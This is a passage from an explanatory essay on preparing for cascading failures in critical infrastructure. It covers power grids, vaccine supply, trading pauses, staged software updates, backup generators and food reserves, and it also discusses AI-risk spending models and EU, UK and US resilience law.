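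Puerto Rico gives a very rough lower figure. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than usual died there in the five months or so after Hurricane Maria, or about 0.09% of the population. If deaths rose in proportion to the person-days without power, a year-long blackout of the United States would kill about 1.2 million people. This is almost certainly too low, because Puerto Rico had outside help and got its power back gradually. Without outside help or any return of power, deaths would probably rise more and more steeply as the blackout went on, because supplies would run out and untreated water would spread disease.

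The claim also assumes that the power would stay off everywhere for a year. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund, calculated that a single high-altitude explosion could black out several states but would probably destroy few large transformers. People who had worked for the EMP Commission disputed the institute's methods and thought it understated the danger.

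The 90% figure is therefore not usable as an estimate. If the whole country went without power for a year, with little fuel and no help from abroad, tens of millions of deaths would be plausible, but nobody has shown how likely those conditions are. Even 90% of Americans would be about 306 million people, or under 4% of the world's population, below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. The blackout would reach that threshold only if it also caused several hundred million deaths in other countries, perhaps through the loss of American food exports or a financial collapse.

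## Preparing for failures that spread

A government can prepare for a long blackout without first settling how many people it would kill. It can make the blackout less likely, stop it from spreading, or help people live through it. To compare these three layers of prevention, response and resilience, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the chance that a particular danger causes human extinction as:

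p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Suppose c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, so p is 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves p, so the best investment is the halving that costs least. A cut of one percentage point helps more when the starting probability is smaller. Reducing c from 10% to 9% lowers p by a tenth, but reducing e from 5% to 4% lowers it by a fifth. A neglected layer is often the cheapest to improve, because nobody has taken the easy steps. But some layers can hardly be improved. If a large asteroid struck, the catastrophe would almost certainly be global, so the money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand and on feeding people afterwards.

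The halving rule works even if the three chances are related, because g and e are already conditional on the earlier failures. But it assumes that improving one layer leaves the others unchanged, and the paper doesn't model the exceptions. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might slow the virus but also slow research on a treatment. A measure that halved g but raised e by half would reduce p by only a quarter.

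The formula also counts only extinction. A shelter for the last few thousand survivors lowers e but does nothing for the victims of a smaller disaster. Anyone who also cares about smaller disasters has a reason to put more money into prevention.

The choice of remedy also depends on how the damage happens.

| How the damage happens | Remedy | Working practice |
|---|---|---|
| An essential part fails | Spare capacity | The N−1 rule for power grids |
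| One cause disables every copy | Different designs or suppliers | Buying vaccine from several manufacturers |
| One failure causes the next | Separation | Splitting a power grid into islands |
| The failure outruns the response | Delay | Trading pauses and staged software updates |
| Repairs take longer than people can wait | Tested equipment and stores | Generator tests and food reserves |

### Surviving any single loss

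Power grids normally follow the N−1 rule, where N is the number of components. CORDIS's *New reliability criteria for power system management*, a summary of an EU research project, defines it as a requirement that, if one relevant component fails, the others can cope without exceeding the grid's security limits. Operators simulate the loss of each important component in turn. If a loss would overload something else, they change which power stations are running or, over several years, build more capacity.

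The rule's main drawback is that it leaves capacity idle. If two lines can carry 100 megawatts each, the rule limits their combined load to 100 megawatts, so that either could carry it all if the other failed. With five such lines sharing the load equally, the limit is 400 megawatts, and only a fifth of the capacity is idle.

Most line outages in the American utility records caused no further outages. This is consistent with the N−1 rule working, although the records don't show how much is due to the rule and how much to other precautions. The rule works only if operators know the state of their grid. After a loss, North American operators generally have 30 minutes to make the grid secure again. In Ohio in 2003, operators did not know they had lost the first major line, and the second failed 26 minutes later.

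The rule does not cover several losses at once. A grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs of losses and about 166 million possible groups of three. Making the grid survive the loss of any pair would leave much more equipment idle. The rule also treats a line that fails every year the same as one that fails once a century. The project that CORDIS describes tried an approach based on probabilities, which can give more weight to likelier and costlier failures. The large savings mentioned in the summary are a forecast by the project's supporters.

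A grid can also fail when it has enough spare power. The first three large losses of generation in Spain's 2025 blackout totalled 2,010 megawatts, less than the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts that continental Europe's reserves are meant to cover. But those reserves replace missing generation, and Spain's problem was excess voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) therefore recommends defence plans that allow for fast voltage changes.

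Spare capacity may get used up over time. Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008), in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*, compare upgrading a power line to widening a road, which relieves congestion at first but may attract traffic until the road is full again. They simulated a grid in which demand kept growing and they upgraded any line that failed the N−1 test. Outages settled into a steady long-run pattern, so the upgrades did not keep making the grid safer. A regulator who wants a lasting safety margin has to stop companies from using it up.

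### More than one supplier

In October 2004, British regulators suspended the licence of a vaccine factory in Liverpool because of contamination. The United States had expected the factory to supply about 48 million doses, nearly half of its flu vaccine for that winter. The country had only one other large supplier and had to ration the vaccine. Britain had ordered from several other manufacturers and replaced most of what it lost. It also needed far fewer doses, which were easier to find, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of having more suppliers.

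Each extra supplier costs money even in good years. Regulators must inspect another factory, and smaller orders tend to cost more per dose. But the extra cost can be small compared with the loss it prevents. In the earlier example of an input worth 2% of output, losing half of the input cut output by only about 2%, but losing all of it cut output to zero. If a second supplier made the input 10% more expensive, the country would pay 0.2% of output a year. That would be worth paying if a single supplier would fail completely for a year more often than about once in 500 years.

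A second supplier helps only if it lowers β, the share of failures that affect both suppliers at once. Two AI assistants from different companies may run on the same underlying model, and their customers may not know it. Thapa and colleagues recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, data and other components in each product. A hospital could use these lists to check whether its backup product shares components with its main one, though the lists would not make the products more different.

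### Cutting connections

The power lines between Spain and France disconnected during the April 2025 blackout, which kept it from spreading. ENTSO-E found that only a small area of south-western France briefly lost power, and that the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. But the disconnection also cut Spain and Portugal off from their neighbours' support when they needed it.

In a planned separation, engineers choose in advance where to divide a power grid, preferably along lines that carry little power, so that each part can balance its own supply and demand. An unplanned split on 8 January 2021 showed that large parts of a grid can keep running on their own. A fault at a Croatian substation divided the continental European grid in two and left the north-western part short of about 6 gigawatts. Operators in France and Italy disconnected factories that had agreed to be cut off in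 return for payment. Nearly all households kept their power, and operators rejoined the two parts about an hour later.

Where a manager should cut a network depends on how failures spread through it. Ruhl explains that if each failure spreads to its neighbour, the manager can cut the links ahead of the failure. An overload, however, may reappear far away, so the manager may have to shut down a much larger area. In October 2019, a Californian electricity company began cutting power to nearly 800,000 customers because strong winds could make its lines start wildfires. Such a shutdown can do more harm than the failure it prevents, especially to people who use medical equipment at home. Ruhl also describes a less drastic option, small local grids that let hospitals run on their own wind or solar power.

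For AI systems, Thapa and colleagues propose "bounded deployment", in which the operator limits what the system may do and which networks it can reach, requires a person's approval for risky actions, and keeps a way to undo them. This makes the system slower and less convenient. The proposal follows from how failures spread, but they do not measure how many failures it would stop.

### Adding delay

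At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that an explosion at the White House had injured President Obama. Ruhl recounts that trading programs apparently reacted to the report, and the S&P 500 lost almost 1% of its value, about $130 billion, within a couple of minutes. The programs traded on the story faster than any journalist could have checked it. Prices recovered once the AP corrected the report.

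American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close. They pause again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. In March 2020, the fall reached 7% on four days but never 13%. The pauses may have helped, as the five-second pause in 2010 seems to have done, but we can't know how far prices would have fallen without them.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced rules that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended the rules. Economists have suggested that investors rushed to sell before they lost the chance, which pushed prices towards the limit. A pause is therefore more likely to calm a market if traders expect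 it to reopen soon. Even a short pause, however, stops people who urgently need to sell from doing so.

Software companies add delay by sending an update to a few computers and watching for problems before sending it to the rest. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. If it had sent the file to only 1% of its customers' computers in that time, the file would have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun releasing such files in stages.

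Staging is less likely to catch rare faults. If an update crashes one computer in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 computers has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. The trial also has to include the different kinds of computer that customers use. During the trial, the remaining customers wait for an update that may fix a flaw attackers already know about. A delay of a few hours is probably sensible for an urgent security fix, but several weeks could do more harm than a faulty update.

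### Equipment and food for recovery

A backup generator can be broken for months before anyone needs it. Suppose that hidden faults appear at a rate of r per year and that staff find and repair them at tests T years apart. When faults are rare, the average chance that the generator is broken at any moment is approximately:

Chance of being broken = r × T / 2

If a backup generator develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, the chance that it won't work when needed is 5% with yearly tests and 0.4% with monthly tests. Testing takes staff time and fuel, and each test causes some wear, so daily testing would probably do more harm than good.

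American hospitals generally have to run their emergency generators for at least 30 minutes every month, but a test on an ordinary day can miss a weakness that the generators share. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, Bellevue Hospital had generators on its thirteenth floor, but their fuel pumps were in the basement and flooded. Staff carried fuel up the stairs, and the hospital eventually had to evacuate its patients. Running the generators with the basement out of use would have been a more realistic test.

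After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E's panel also recommended better testing of power stations that can restart a grid, and better communications for restoring it. Restart plans must survive the failure too, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

Food reserves help people survive until repairs are complete. Switzerland requires companies to hold about three or four months' worth of staple foods such as sugar, rice and wheat, as well as reserves of fuel and medicines. Consumers pay for all these reserves through slightly higher prices, very roughly 15 francs a person each year. In 2018, when low water on the Rhine delayed barges, the government allowed companies to use some of their fuel reserves. This is good evidence that such reserves help during a short interruption in one country's supply.

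A store for a global catastrophe would be much harder to fill. Supplying eight billion people with a year's calories, at 250 kilograms of maize each, would take about two billion tonnes, or some 70% of the world's annual cereal harvest. Governments that bought so much in a few years would raise prices and could cause the hunger they were trying to prevent, so they would have to build up the stores slowly. If an event blocked sunlight for several years, the stores would only give people time to produce food in other ways.

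### How much to spend

American government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so they consider it worth spending up to $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death. At the same rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that this is more than annual American GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over the 10 to 20 years before the danger might arrive, the $100,000 would come to about 5% to 10% of income a year.

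Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death, although he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes him as saying that the right amount for AI is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In his February 2026 slides, he suggests spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of American GDP, on safety, which is far less than the calculation would allow.

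The $100,000 figure assumes that the money removes the whole risk. Jones's paper drops this assumption and uses a formula equivalent to:

Remaining risk = δ × (1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^X)

Here δ is the original risk, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and X is total spending in years of GDP. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one full year of GDP would eliminate. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years, and φ and ξ are both 0.5. The table shows the optimal spending in his model.

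| Assumption | Best spending each year (share of GDP) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Less effective spending (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| More effective spending (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Original risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |

The best amount to spend is lower when spending is very effective, because less is needed, and when it is ineffective, because each dollar achieves less. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best amount falls to zero if spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than about a sixth of the removable risk, or if the original risk is only 0.1%.

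Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he had chosen. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges, and nobody has measured how effective such spending would be. The paper gives good reason to study that effectiveness but only weak support for any particular budget.

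The large figures do not depend on concern for future generations, whom Jones's baseline gives no value. Giving them even a modest value raises the recommended spending to 29.5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

The effectiveness of a specific measure is easier to estimate than that of AI safety as a whole. Suppose a food reserve costs $20 a person each year and would save one person in ten during a disaster. If we value a life at $10 million, the reserve would be worth the money if such a disaster happened once in 50,000 years.

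### When to start

A measure that takes longer to complete than the time a warning would give has to start before the warning. Factories may need two years or more to deliver a large transformer, and a water company may need years to replace its old control systems. A restart exercise takes months to organise. Staff can disconnect pump controls from the internet within hours, but they need to have learned beforehand how to run the pumps by hand.

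If a closed AI model showed a dangerous new hacking ability, defenders might have only a few months to prepare before downloadable models caught up. That would be enough time to practise a restart, but not to order and install transformers. In his slides, Jones advises using the years before AI transforms the economy to prepare. If harm comes before the benefits, as he fears, there will be less time to prepare for the harm than for the changes to jobs and incomes.

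Waiting is sensible for measures that are quick to introduce and expensive to maintain. A measure is worth keeping ready when:

Annual chance of the event × loss prevented > annual cost

A measure that costs $1 million a year and would prevent a $500 million loss is worth its cost only if the event's annual chance is above 0.2%. Below that, it is cheaper to wait, provided that somebody is watching for the chance to rise. A government can also do the slow parts of a measure early and leave the quick parts until they are needed. For example, it might approve a second vaccine manufacturer now but buy most of the doses only when an outbreak begins.

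Preparing too early wastes money if supplies expire or equipment becomes obsolete, and preparing for the wrong event can waste even more. By 2013, Britain had spent £424 million on the flu drug Tamiflu, which was no use against Covid-19. In 2024, the public inquiry into Britain's response concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Tamiflu might still have been a reasonable purchase, since flu was a serious danger, but a plan built mainly around flu left the country underprepared for a different virus.

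### Planning for a hazard or for a lost service

Most emergency plans start from a named hazard, such as a flood or a cyberattack, and its estimated likelihood and effects. Planners can instead start from a lost service, for example by working out how a city would manage for ten days without electricity, whatever the cause. The N−1 rule already takes this approach by requiring a grid to survive the loss of a line, whether a tree, a storm or an attacker caused it.

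Pescaroli and colleagues argue that planners tend to separate natural from technological hazards and to concentrate on the most likely triggers. Planners who do this may miss weaknesses that many different hazards could expose. Different disasters can also create the same needs. For example, people need meals they can eat without cooking after a long power cut, whether a hurricane or a cyberattack caused it.

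Starting with the service also helps when several disasters happen together. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, by ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after catastrophes, describes how Covid-19 restrictions coincided with one of the worst locust outbreaks in decades. Together they reduced food supplies more than either would have alone. People planning separately for a pandemic and for locusts could each have assumed that food and workers would be available from elsewhere.

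But the cause still matters, because planners have to think about particular hazards to know whether to trim trees or repair a software flaw. The cause also affects recovery. After a storm, engineers can usually reconnect a computer once it has power, but after a cyberattack they first have to check that it won't infect other computers. During a pandemic, repair crews may be unable to share a vehicle. Pescaroli and colleagues therefore present their approach as an addition to hazard planning. A sensible plan would start with the service and then test the response against several causes.

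British financial regulators have made this approach compulsory. Since March 2025, banks have had to show that they can keep disruption to each important service, such as payments, within a maximum tolerable level that they set themselves. Regulators expect them to test this against severe but plausible events. A generous limit is easier to meet, so the rule depends on regulators challenging the limits banks set.

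### What the law requires

The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive also focuses on keeping services running. It gave governments until July 2026 to identify the organisations that provide essential services such as power, water and health care. Those organisations then have about ten months to put resilience measures in place, so many of the duties will not apply until 2027. Each country sets its own penalties.

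A second EU law, NIS2, deals with the security of computer systems. It covers cloud companies and data centres directly, and requires other important organisations to manage the risks from their suppliers. For the most important organisations, member states must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had to put NIS2 into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so.

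The EU's strictest rules on shared suppliers apply to finance. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology suppliers and plan how to leave the important ones. Regulators can use the registers to see which suppliers many firms share. In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which they now oversee directly. They can impose a daily penalty on a supplier that refuses to cooperate, of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The first list included no company that mainly develops AI models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require them to keep their services running for hospitals or banks.

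Britain has similar powers over critical suppliers to finance, which took effect in January 2025. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet named any supplier. Outside finance, Britain's 2018 computer security regulations cover essential services and cloud providers, with fines of up to £17 million. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend these regulations to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' computers, and other critical suppliers.

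The United States has no single law of this kind. Its strongest rules cover the main power grid. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards compulsory, including a version of the N−1 rule and a requirement for restart plans. Regulators enforce these standards, and Florida Power & Light paid $25 million over a 2008 blackout. Water companies face weaker supervision. Those serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and write an emergency plan, but in 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than 70% of the companies it had recently inspected were breaking these rules. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but the agency responsible missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing the detailed rules.

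| Law | Does it cover cloud suppliers? | Does it cover AI model suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 | Yes, directly | Only if they also provide a listed service, such as cloud computing |
| EU: DORA | Yes, if regulators name them as critical | It could, but the first list named no specialist AI developer |
| UK: critical suppliers to finance | Yes, if the government names them | It could, but the government had named nobody by January 2026 |
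| US: power grid standards | Mainly through duties on electricity companies | Mainly through duties on electricity companies |

American banking regulators can also examine companies that provide services to banks, including cloud companies. But none of these laws creates a register of AI suppliers across all sectors. A hospital, a bank and a power company could therefore depend on the same model without any regulator knowing.
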